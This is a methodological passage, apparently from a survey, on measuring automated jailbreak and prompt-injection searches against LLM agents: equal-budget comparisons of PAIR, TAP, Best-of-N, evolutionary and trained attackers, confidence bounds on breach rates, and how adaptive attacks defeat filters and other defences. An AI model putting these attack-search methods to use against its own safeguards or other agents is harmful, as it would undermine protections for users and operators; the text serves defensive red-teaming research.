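Every method should attack the same version of the target agent, with the same goals, attacker model and judge. The starting texts should match too, since they produced much of AgentVigil's lead over handwritten attacks. The tester then gives each method the same total budget. For a test with $n$ cases, the cost per case is

$$\frac{F}{n}+\sum_{m}\left(a_m I_m+b_m O_m\right)$$

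where the sum runs over the attacker model, the target and the judge. $I_m$ and $O_m$ are the tokens that model $m$ reads and writes per case, and $a_m$ and $b_m$ are their prices. $F$ is the cost of preparation, such as training an attacker or tuning the search.

The average number of calls per success must include the calls spent on failed cases. Suppose a method succeeds on 10 of 20 cases after 8 calls each and spends 100 calls on each of the other 10. The average is 8 calls per success if the tester leaves out the failures and 108 if the tester includes them.

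Some published comparisons handle budgets differently. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) runs each attack with the settings from its own paper and plots success against token use. This is a good way to check whether published results hold up, but a high score may still come from a large budget. PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites one prompt, scores well there but uses far more tokens than several attacks with competitive scores. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) combines success and budget use in one score, with a penalty that grows with the square of the number of steps. The penalty depends on a fixed weight for steps, so a curve of success against budget is more useful to testers who would weigh them differently.

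### What equal numbers of target calls hide

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks at the same number of target calls. Every attack has to call the target, providers limit those calls, and anyone can count them. Each reply counts as one call, even if a single request returns several. Counting target calls is the right measure for an attacker whose account may be blocked, but it leaves out most of the computation that some methods use.

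Suppose three methods each call the toy agent 100 times. For each message it sends, the branching method first writes two candidates and has a judge check both for relevance.

| Method | Target calls | Attacker calls | Judge calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, with a program varying the text | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Iterative refinement | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Branching with pruning | 100 | 200 | 300 | 600 |

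With the branching search's budget, repeated sampling could have called the agent 300 times. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, that would raise the chance of at least one success from 63% to 95%.

He and colleagues found a real case of this in ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites requests with a language model. It needed only 3.9 target calls per goal on average, but it checks each draft before sending it and may call the attacker model many times before it calls the target. None of the attacks that used an attacker model was efficient in both attacker calls and target calls.

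Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, instead measured computation in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations. They use the same estimate as Wei and colleagues, twice a model's parameters times its tokens, and for PAIR they add it up over the target, judge and attacker. The target's replies averaged 180 to 320 tokens, while the judge's input averaged 1,800 to 2,200. If the target and the judge are the same size, judging a reply therefore takes about eight times as much computation as writing it. (Their count leaves out the target's reading, so it would underestimate the cost of a long conversation.)

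A much simpler attack than PAIR picks one of eight fixed templates at random for each attempt. On all nine models tested with both attacks, the random templates reached a 50% success rate with less computation, although PAIR had the higher success rate after ten queries on three of them.

| Model | Computation to reach 50%, PAIR | Computation to reach 50%, random templates | Success after ten queries, PAIR | Success after ten queries, random templates |
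|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B (DPO version) | 79.9 TFLOPs | 40.9 TFLOPs | 75% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9 TFLOPs | 22.8 TFLOPs | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.3 TFLOPs | 21.2 TFLOPs | 98% | 86% |

A tester who counted only queries would prefer PAIR on these three models. On Qwen3-4B, PAIR could also be the better choice for a tester who counted computation, because it broke cases that the random templates had not broken after ten tries.

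Nobody outside the provider can count FLOPs for a closed model, as He and colleagues point out. The tester can use the provider's token prices instead.

### Tuning the repeated-sampling baseline

Independent repeated sampling is the natural baseline for any search. The tester makes many attempts, often with small random changes, without using the result of one to choose the next. The tester can't learn from failures this way, but can run the attempts in parallel, needs no attacker model and can't get stuck on a bad idea.

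This method still requires choosing how many replies to collect for each variation of the text. Suppose half of all variations work 40% of the time and the rest never work. With 12 target calls, trying 12 variations once each succeeds 93% of the time, while trying six variations twice each succeeds 90% of the time. Collecting two replies becomes the better choice if reading a new variation and writing a reply each use one unit of the budget, and extra replies to the same variation don't require reading it again. Twelve units then cover six variations with one reply each, which succeeds 74% of the time, or four variations with two replies each, which succeeds 79% of the time.

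*Escaping Alignment* (2026) proves that an attacker should never repeat a variation if a repeat takes as much computation as a new variation. But when reading a prompt takes as much computation as writing one reply, the paper's fitted model gives about four replies per variation as the best number. A comparison that matches computation but uses one reply per variation therefore makes repeated sampling look weaker than it is.

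### PAIR and Tree of Attacks against repeated sampling

In PAIR, an attacker model revises its last prompt using the target's reply and the judge's verdict. PAIR follows one line of revision at a time, so a poor early idea can use up the whole budget. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) generates several revisions at each step, removes the irrelevant ones before they reach the target, and keeps the drafts that score best. Like a beam search, it explores several ideas at once but never returns to one it has dropped. Both methods send each draft to the target in a fresh session.

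He and colleagues gave each attack up to 100 target calls per goal. The attacks that needed an attacker model all used the same small one, Qwen2.5-7B. Best-of-N, which samples repeatedly with small random changes, didn't need one. The table shows success rates on 200 HarmBench goals.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Two gpt-oss models | GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight handwritten templates | 95.5% | 96.0% | 89.5%, 83.5% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
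| Best-of-N | 96.0% | 93.0% | 92.0%, 71.0% | 54.5% | 81.3% |
| TAP | 91.5% | 94.5% | 58.0%, 22.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 74.5% | 41.0%, 30.5% | 78.5% | 60.8% |
| GPTFuzzer | 78.5% | 82.5% | 27.0%, 15.5% | 15.0% | 43.7% |

The best method depended on the budget and the target. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP led Best-of-N 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls but trailed 91.5% to 96.0% after 100. TAP finished 30 points ahead on GPT-4o and far behind on both gpt-oss models. GPTFuzzer, which uses fuzzing as AgentVigil does, is probably the closest of these methods to MCTS, and it had the lowest average in the table. But it also alters its texts differently from the others, so its low score can't be attributed to its selection rule alone.

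Two features of the test probably favour the simple methods. Each call contained a single prompt with no earlier conversation, so one message couldn't set up a later one. The judge was an automated classifier, LlamaGuard4, so some of Best-of-N's successes could be false positives, as some were in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

*Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) comes closer to matching total cost. It compares parallel sampling by an attacker model with two refinement methods, first with equal attacker calls and then with equal tokens, counting each output token as three input tokens. Parallel sampling did better with most attacker models, though according to the paper this requires a model that follows instructions well. Because parallel sampling is the paper's own method, an independent test would be useful.

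Newer models show a similar pattern. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), 247 of TAP's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step, as did 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. TAP has no feedback to use at that point, so about half of its successes involved no refinement. The study concludes that deeper iteration brings diminishing returns. But some decline is inevitable because the easy cases drop out first, so it doesn't show that fresh attempts would have done better on the hard cases that remain.

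### IterInject and AgentVigil on the same agents

In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied refinement to indirect prompt injection. After each run, a program labels the result as a success, a partial success, a detected attack or an ignored one, and explains the label. A language model reads the label, the explanation and all the earlier attempts, then rewrites the planted text. The method gets more information from a failed run than AgentVigil does, but it mostly works on one text at a time.

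They compared it with their own version of AgentVigil on 510 AgentDojo cases and 248 InjecAgent cases.

| Target model | AgentDojo, handwritten | AgentDojo, AgentVigil | AgentDojo, IterInject | InjecAgent, AgentVigil | InjecAgent, IterInject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 11.6% | 18.2% | 17.5% | 18.2% | 33.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 23.1% | 26.5% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 39.2% | 47.8% | 91.5% | 90.3% |
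| Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3% | 29.0% | 32.4% | 53.6% | 64.5% |

IterInject was clearly ahead in about half of these comparisons, but the budgets may have been quite different. On AgentDojo, both methods were limited to seven iterations. AgentVigil wrote three texts per iteration, or at most 21 per case. IterInject had ten starting disguises, and its pseudocode applies the limit to each one separately, which would allow up to 70 runs of the agent. Chen and colleagues do not report total runs or tokens. Their AgentDojo version of AgentVigil also started from the benchmark's handwritten attack and lacked the collection of starting texts that had produced most of the original's gain there. All the results come from single runs.

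On AgentDojo, 443 of IterInject's 633 successes across the four models came from the initial text rather than from refinement. Refinement mattered more on InjecAgent. In an ablation with Qwen3.5-27B on attacks that ask for a directly harmful action, disguises alone succeeded 24.2% of the time, refinement alone 18.3%, and the two together 66.7%. The combined version used more iterations than disguises alone, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

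Attack budgets can differ widely, as in a test on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the model MiniMax-M2.1. IterInject succeeded on five of nine targets, while the plain instruction succeeded on one. IterInject tried 39 disguises on every target with up to ten iterations each, or as many as 3,510 runs. Only 46 of the 351 combinations of disguise and target succeeded. The test shows that the weaknesses exist, but not that refinement is an efficient way to find them.

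### Evolutionary search in T-MAP

Evolutionary search keeps a population of attacks, changes or combines the better ones, and replaces the worse ones. It can reuse an idea from one goal on another, which tree search can't do when each goal has a separate tree. But it doesn't record which early move led to which result, as a tree does.

*T-MAP* (2026) uses this approach on agents whose users ask for something harmful. Its population is a grid of eight kinds of risk by eight styles of attack, with one prompt in each of the 64 cells. To improve a cell's prompt, one model compares the log of that cell's failed run with the log of a successful run from elsewhere in the grid, and another model writes a new prompt. T-MAP also records which sequences of tool calls have tended to work. A judge rates each run as refused, failed with a tool error, partly complete or complete, and the better prompt stays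 in the cell.

The experiment tested attacks on GPT-5-mini in five environments, including Slack, Gmail and a file system. Each method except the one-prompt baseline tried 300 prompts per environment. An attack succeeded only if the agent used its tools to carry out the whole harmful task, which is a stricter criterion than giving a harmful reply.

| Method | Average success rate | Refusals | Different successful tool sequences |
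|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt per cell | 1.9% | 87.8% | 1.2 |
| Repeated independent trials | 10.0% | 63.1% | 6.0 |
| Refinement within each cell | 15.6% | 50.3% | 9.2 |
| Evolution without log analysis | 32.5% | 23.1% | 12.8 |
| T-MAP | 57.8% | 12.5% | 21.8 |

The budgets allow the same number of target runs, but T-MAP uses more compute overall because it makes extra calls for each prompt to analyse logs and update its record of tool sequences. These calls are unlikely to explain its lead. If every cell had the same 1.9% chance per attempt, repeated trials would need about 45 attempts per cell, or 2,900 in all, to reach 57.8%. Cells differ in difficulty, so the real number would probably be higher. Each T-MAP attempt would have to use nearly ten times as much compute as an independent one to cancel the advantage.

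This is the best evidence so far that learning from an agent's failures can beat repeated sampling. The experiment didn't include tree search, so it isn't evidence that tree search helps. The baseline also had only about five attempts per cell, which may be too few, since Best-of-N overtook TAP somewhere between 5 and 100 calls.

### Moving the search cost into training

A trained attacker does most of its searching before the test begins. OpenAI's GPT-Red works this way, and so does DialTree, the attacker from *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*. DialTree starts as Llama-3.1-8B, learns the format from 397 example conversations, and then trains on 500 goals against a very small target, Llama-3.2-1B.

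During training, each goal has its own tree of conversations. The attacker writes four messages at every node, the target answers, and the search continues for up to five turns. If more than 32 nodes pass the format and relevance checks at any turn, the program keeps 32 of them at random. Successful conversations get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, and training makes the messages from successful conversations more likely. The search doesn't use UCT or a value estimate, since the tree is only used to compare messages sent after the same dialogue.

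DialTree runs a single conversation of up to five turns at test time, with no tree. It succeeded on an average of 81.5% of HarmBench goals across 12 models, compared with 22.4% for TAP. It sent an average of 2.8 messages per goal on the ten models with published counts, while TAP and PAIR sent around 40.

Those counts leave out the calls used to train the attacker. With DialTree's main settings, a full tree keeps at most 4 + 16 + 32 + 32 + 32 = 116 exchanges. Over 500 goals and ten passes through the data, that is up to 580,000 exchanges, or about 1.7 million calls if each exchange needs an attacker, a target and a judge. If the trained attacker then needs 15 calls per case where a search would use 600, it saves 585 calls per case and makes up for the training calls after about 3,000 cases. In money, the break-even point would come much earlier because the training calls go to small models,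 but this count leaves out the cost of updating the attacker's weights. Training a new attacker makes no sense for a single test with 20 cases, though using one that somebody else has already trained might.

The paper's cost comparison also leaves out DialTree's training runs on eight A100 GPUs. It lists X-Teaming, a rival that uses several cooperating models, at about $79.80 per target for five attempts at each goal, and DialTree as having no API cost.

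Trees did help during training. With 200 goals and two messages per node, DialTree averaged 77.3% across ten target models, while the same training on separate conversations averaged 68.8%. The tree may also have needed less interaction. A full tree with two branches per node and five turns has 32 endings but only 62 exchanges (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32), while 32 separate five-turn conversations have 160. The gain is somewhat uncertain because results on individual closed models varied across repeated training runs, with standard deviations of 3 to 11 points.

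### Letting a program design the search

The choice between these methods can be automated. In *AgenticRed*, Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write complete attack programs, test them and use the results to write better ones. Each of the ten generations produced three programs. Each program attempted 16 goals, and the best of the three then attempted 50, for a total of 980 goal attempts before the final test.

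With Llama-2-7B as the practice target, the programs mutated and recombined earlier prompts in all ten generations. GPT-5's repeated use of this method, evolutionary search, does not necessarily make it better than MCTS. Yuan and colleagues found that the programs kept reusing familiar ideas from published research. When the researchers removed the stronger of the two human-designed starting programs, progress stopped after the second generation.

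The results illustrate how much a success rate depends on the number of queries. On seven closed or very large models, the best program developed through practice on Qwen3-8B succeeded 69.7% of the time and used 48.7 queries per success. The best program developed through practice on Llama-2-7B succeeded 84.6% of the time but used 323.7 queries per success. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the second program's success rate was only six percentage points higher, although it used about 17 times as many queries. The paper takes its success rates for rival methods from another publication, so they don't show which method is best with the same query budget.

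*Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports 7.9 queries per success for its breadth-first dialogue search, compared with 26.4 for TAP and 35.3 for PAIR. These figures call for similar caution because the paper doesn't count its judge calls.

### When a tree should beat repeated attempts

Tree search helps most when an early move determines whether later ones can work, and a score shows this early. Suppose 10% of openings to the toy agent are workable, and 20% of the five-turn continuations from a workable opening succeed. At three calls per turn, a separate six-turn conversation uses 18 calls and succeeds 2% of the time, so the first success takes 900 calls on average.

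With a perfect score for openings, the search would need ten openings on average to find a workable one, which would take 30 calls. It would then need an average of five continuations at 15 calls each, bringing the total to 105 calls. The advantage shrinks quickly as the score becomes less accurate. If half of the hopeless openings also pass and the search tries one continuation of each opening that passes, the average rises to about 560 calls.

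The calculation assumes that returning to the opening uses none of the search budget. Without snapshots, replaying the task and restoring the mailbox would use some of it, further reducing tree search's advantage.

Repeated sampling is the better choice when one message decides the result, success depends mainly on a lucky reply, or the judge can only tell complete success from failure. It also suits an agent that the tester can restart but can't return to an intermediate state. A strict limit on attempts weakens the case for repeated sampling, because the tester can't replace failed attempts. For example, TAP was ahead of Best-of-N after five calls.

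None of these studies compares MCTS with repeated sampling, PAIR, TAP and evolutionary search on the same tool-using agent at equal total cost. *Value Probes* compared its method with Petri using equal numbers of tokens, but it used beam search rather than MCTS. He et al. compared methods using equal numbers of calls to the target, but only for single prompts. T-MAP's baselines include no tree search, and DialTree compares trees with separate conversations only in training.

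A tester can run a small version of the missing comparison with three methods, each using the same models and total token budget. The first is a tree search with UCT, the second grows the same kind of tree but picks the next node at random, and the third runs separate conversations. Comparing the first two shows whether any gain comes from UCT or just from branching. With 20 cases, only a large difference will be convincing. If UCT breaks five cases that the random tree misses, and the reverse never happens, a two-sided sign test puts the probability of a split that uneven by chance at 6%. With six such cases, the probability falls to 3%.

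## What a successful or failed search shows about robustness

Suppose a tree search gets the toy agent to send a file in 3 of 20 test cases and finds no breach in the other 17. If the breaches recur in fresh runs, they prove that the agent can break its rule. The 17 cases without a breach are much weaker evidence that it usually keeps the rule.

### What a reproduced success proves

A reproduced breach shows that an agent is vulnerable, even if other runs find nothing. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They don't consider a defence robust if it fails against even one attack that adapts to it.

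A breach doesn't show how often the agent will fail in use. If a planted email works in 8 of 20 fresh runs, the 40% rate applies only when that email is in the inbox and the employee makes one of the tested requests. If one incoming email in 100,000 carries an attack this effective, and the agent reads half of all incoming emails, it would leak a file about twice per million emails received. If someone publishes the text and others copy it, the number of leaks could rise a thousandfold without any change to the agent.

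The choice of test cases also affects the success rate. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 420 combinations of user task and attacker's goal. Running two long searches on all of them could have taken 209,160 runs of the agent for every defence, so they picked 40 combinations that simple attacks had already broken on an undefended model. This is a sensible way to use a limited search budget, but the resulting success rate is a stress test of known weak spots and, as they point out, doesn't estimate the rate over all 420.

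### No breaches in 300 independent trials

Suppose the tester instead runs 300 independent trials, drawing each planted email and user request at random from a defined collection, and no file leaves the company. If the agent's true breach rate is $p$, the chance of 300 clean trials is $(1-p)^{300}$. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

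The bound is about 1%, because if the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of such tests would have found at least one breach. In general, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Independent trials, all clean | Upper bound on the breach rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A result of 0% needs this bound just as other results need a margin of error. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) gives one model's attack success rate as 4.24%, with an interval from 2.42% to 6.67%, and another's as 0.00% with no interval. The percentages are consistent with a test of 330 cases. If those cases were independent, the upper bound for the second model would be 0.9%.

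Whether a 1% breach rate is low enough depends on how often people attack the agent. By the same arithmetic, an attacker who plants 300 emails has a 95% chance of at least one success.

The trials also have to be independent. If the tester runs ten emails 30 times each, the 300 clean runs are strong evidence about those ten emails but much weaker evidence about the collection they came from. The tester drew only ten emails from the collection, so the upper bound on the share of its emails that can cause a breach is 26%.

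### Why the 1% bound doesn't apply to a tree search

A tree search uses earlier results to choose which line to try next, so 300 trials are not 300 random draws. Suppose the attacker model can open a conversation in ten ways, and only opening B can lead to a breach, which it does in 10% of the trials that use it. If each trial picks one of the ten openings at random, 1% of trials will cause a breach, and there is only a 5% chance that 300 trials would all fail to cause one.

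Suppose a search tries each opening three times and then follows the judge's scores. If the early replies to B score low, the search may never return to it. It then misses the weakness 73% of the time ($0.9^3$), even though it also runs 300 trials. With a better judge, it might try B 200 times and almost never miss. The tester can't tell which case produced a clean result without already knowing where the weakness is.

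Even a valid bound from random trials is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who searches. If one email in a million works, 300 random emails will almost certainly all fail, but a search guided by near misses might find a working email within 50 simulations.

A tester can still use the bound by counting each complete search as one trial. Suppose the tester draws 60 cases at random, gives each its own 600-call search and finds no breach. At 95% confidence, the same attacker with the same budget would succeed in at most about 5% of all such cases. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 300 searches without a breach, or 180,000 calls. In the opening example, which had 3 breaches in 20 cases, the 95% interval is 3% to 38%. These calculations assume that the searches are independent, so they can't share a tree or a record of what has worked.

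### Searches that fail because of their set-up

A search may find nothing because the attacker is weak. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) quotes results for attacker models trained with three reinforcement learning methods and tested against GPT-5-nano on InjecAgent. With one attempt per case, the attacker trained with a standard method succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 86% for RL-Hammer and 95% for PISmith. A tester who used only the standard method would have concluded that the model resisted most attacks.

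PISmith failed when its attacker started training directly against frontier models. *Climbing the Hill* keeps PISmith's algorithm and changes only the models the attacker trains against at each stage, to test whether that choice makes the attacker work.

Ma and colleagues compared AutoDojo with four earlier attacks, including AgentVigil, giving each the same number of target runs, which was fewer than the earlier attacks normally use. Against DataFilter, a model that removes injected instructions from what the agent reads, the best of the four succeeded 5.7% of the time and AutoDojo 33.4%. When Ma and colleagues trained RL-Hammer and PISmith on their full published schedules, both improved against nearly every defence, although AutoDojo still did best against eight. They did not give AgentVigil a larger budget in that comparison.

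An attack may also fail because the agent isn't capable enough to carry it out. For example, an agent that can't find a folder won't leak a file from it, but the same agent with a better model might. Ma and colleagues left out AgentDojo's workspace tasks because, in a preliminary test, agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of cases.

### How much fixed tests overstate robustness

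*AgentDojo* (2024) called fixed sets of attacks unsatisfactory because it is easy to build a defence against any specific attack. Its designers wanted other researchers to add adaptive attacks to the benchmark. But according to Ma and colleagues, most developers of defences have tested them only against fixed, handwritten texts.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences of four kinds: added instructions in the prompt, training on known attacks, filters that screen text, and checks that depend on a secret. For each defence, they chose the most promising of four attack methods. Three were automated and used gradients, reinforcement learning, or an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites the attacks. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants.

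Most of the defences' original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% under fixed attacks to 96% under the evolutionary search. Against two prompt-based defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, it rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand, so errors in automated scoring are unlikely to explain these results.

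The study by Nasr and colleagues shows what a determined attacker can do. They assumed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. The benchmarks also differ between defences, so the success rates can't be used to rank the defences.

AutoDojo shows what a much weaker attacker can do. Its search runs for six iterations per target, and its only feedback is how often each text succeeded. Ma and colleagues used it against ten defences. These are the results for four of them on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model.

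| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Filters text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Checks actions against a plan | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Defences that limit what the agent may do generally held up better than filters. CaMeL, which separates planning from reading untrusted text, was the most effective overall, but it caused the largest drop in completed user tasks on four of the five models. Adaptive attacks don't always succeed more often than fixed ones. AutoDojo did worse than the fixed attack against some weak defences, partly because it had to produce a text that differed from all its starting texts. A tester should therefore run both kinds and count a case as broken if either succeeds.

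The measured attack success rate against the PIGuard filter varies widely with the test. AutoDojo succeeded 4.6% of the time when the agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Yang and colleagues' delayed attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time, compared with 14.6% for the original versions. Nasr and colleagues' search, which had access to the filter's confidence score, reached 71%. A claim that a filter "blocks 100% of attacks" could be accurate for the fixed test and badly wrong for the others.

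### What testers and attackers have to work with

| Resource | Authorised tester | Outside attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Tool logs and filter scores, sometimes the model's weights | Often only whether the attack worked |
| Attempts | As many as the sandbox and budget allow | Until the operator blocks the account |
| Time | Usually days or weeks | As long as the agent is in use |
| People and tools | One team with current models | Anyone, including people with newer models |

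More access usually helps a tester find more failures, but not always. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 76% of the time against MELON, a defence that compares two runs of the agent, and 95% when the attacker knew how the defence worked. But when Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo's attacker model the scores from the PIGuard filter and the reason for each failure, the success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The new texts were better at passing the filter but worse at influencing the agent. A tester with full access should therefore also run the search with limited feedback.

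Outside attackers may have much more time in total than a tester. Suppose a single attempt has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a weakness. A tester who makes 1,000 independent attempts has an 18% chance of finding it. If 100 outsiders make 500 attempts each, at least one of them will almost certainly find it.

Automation makes numbers like these plausible. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes a system from the security firm Dreadnode that let one operator run 674 attacks on Llama Scout, an open model from 2025, in about three hours. At that rate, the system could run about 160,000 attacks in a month of continuous use. Its co-creator says skilled people still do better on some kinds of attack, though nobody has formally compared them with the system.

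Nasr and colleagues compared an automated search with hundreds of people on a selected subset of defences and scenarios. The search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people collectively succeeded every time. This shows that an automated search can find no failures where a crowd would find some. A typical person may be no better than the search, since hundreds of people had more chances to succeed.

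The tester may also have the advantage, because account blocking would stop most outsiders from running a 600-call search on the live agent, although they could still practise on a copy.

### What to put in a test report

A reader needs enough detail to tell which attacker the result applies to. For the toy agent, a report could contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent and cases | Version and date; 20 cases drawn at random from 400 |
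| Success against budget | 1 case broken after 100 calls, 2 after 300 and 3 after 600 |
| All model calls | Attacker, target and judge calls, including failed cases, tuning and training |
| Access | Mail log visible, model weights hidden, account blocking switched off |
| Repeats | 20 fresh runs of each successful attack |
| Judge checks | Mail log for every breach; a person reads a sample of flagged and unflagged transcripts |
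| Stopping rule | First confirmed breach or 600 calls, fixed in advance |
| Ordinary work | Share of the employee's requests completed, with and without attacks |

The report should plot success rate against search budget, ideally with a separate curve for each kind of task. AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard was 26.0% after two iterations, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after 12. The overall curve looks nearly flat, but separate curves would show that the travel tasks needed a larger budget. The rates for banking and Slack levelled off by the sixth iteration, while most of the increase for travel came after that.

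Call counts should include the calls used to prepare an attack. *SecOPD* (2026) reports PISmith's success within ten attempts on each of 1,024 cases. That sets a clear limit for the test itself, but a separate attacker had already trained against each defence, so the total effort behind a success was much greater than ten attempts. *PI-Hunter* (2026) gives the average number of queries and tokens for each type of attack, with query averages from about 96 to 127. These averages help in planning a budget, but they don't show how many cases needed far more.

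If the attacker improves over time, evaluators should report which version produced the result. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the success rate throughout the attacker's training, which avoids inflating the score by selecting the best version after seeing the results.

Judges can raise false alarms, so the number of findings means little until someone checks them. Help Net Security warns that people can easily mistake a dashboard with 232 critical findings for security, and that some findings may be scoring errors.

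The stopping rule can also produce a misleadingly clean result. Suppose a search finds a particular weakness 60% of the time. A developer changes the agent after every breach, runs the search again and stops the first time it finds no breach. Even if none of the changes helps, the developer has a 92% chance of getting a clean result within five searches. The report should therefore list every search, including those run on earlier versions of the agent.

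A defense that lowers the attack success rate may also make the agent worse at its normal work. In Ma and colleagues' test with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, PIGuard reduced the fixed attack's success rate to zero, but the agent completed only 54.4% of ordinary user tasks, down from 89.5%.

### Training on the failures that a search finds

Developers can train an agent on the attacks that worked, rewarding it for ignoring the planted text and finishing the user's task. But He, Wang and colleagues found that a larger collection of successful attacks doesn't always produce a more robust agent.

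PISmith and RL-Hammer were used to attack Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. One copy of the model was trained on each collection, and both copies were then tested with three new attacks on the 40 AgentDojo combinations described earlier.

The worst-case hijacking rate is the highest success rate among the three attacks. After reinforcement learning, it was 47.5% for the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's. He, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B and with supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate recorded correct actions. They also tested a third collection, which came from their own tool, PIPETTE-Red.

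| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. But each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so outside the main comparison the two collections differ by only one or two tasks. In the main comparison, the results are 19 tasks against 11. If the two copies were equally robust, separate samples of 40 tasks would still differ by at least eight tasks about one time in ten. Both copies faced the same tasks, so comparing their results task by task would be a better test.

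PIPETTE-Red collected the most attacks on both models, including 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and produced the most robust agent every time, so a large collection isn't harmful in itself. He, Wang and colleagues think the variety of attacks explains the difference in robustness. An attacker model that finds a working method tends to reuse it with new wording. RL-Hammer and PISmith both encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in the text, not in how the attacks work.

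PIPETTE-Red gives its attacker an extra reward for successful attacks that use a new method. To compare its collection of attacks with RL-Hammer's, He, Wang and colleagues use a language model to describe how each attack works, then reduce the descriptions to 32 recurring methods. Another model scores how well those methods explain a set of unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20 out of 1, while PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60. The researchers have not checked these scores against human judgements. The collections also differ in size and sampling, and the researchers don't claim that low variety is the only cause of weak defences.

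When a vendor says it has tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) suggests asking how many were the same attack. A tester can group successful attacks by method and report the number of groups alongside the total. A developer can also leave one group out of training and check whether the trained agent resists those attacks.

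The full PIPETTE method also trains the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. He, Wang and colleagues tested the resulting agents with two attackers, TAP and an evolutionary search like the one Nasr and colleagues used. The attackers made up to about 250 attempts on each of the 40 combinations.

| Model | TAP, before training | Evolutionary search, before training | TAP, after PIPETTE | Evolutionary search, after PIPETTE |
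|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% | 17.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0% | 70.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.0% | 92.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

PIPETTE greatly reduced the success of both attackers. But TAP found fewer breaches than the evolutionary search on every model, so a tester who had run only TAP would have underestimated the remaining risk. The highest rate after training, 10%, is 4 successes in 40. For a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 3% to 24%.

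Both searches used an attacker model with only 4 billion parameters and no instructions specific to PIPETTE. The same evolutionary search succeeded only 12.5% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, whereas Nasr and colleagues reported 96%. Part of that gap probably comes from the target, since the search reached only 17.5% on the same Llama model without a defence. The low rates after PIPETTE training could rise with a stronger attacker or a larger budget.

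He, Wang and colleagues also collected all their training attacks before they trained the agent, so they couldn't find weaknesses that appeared only after retraining. CoDeL repeats its search after each update.
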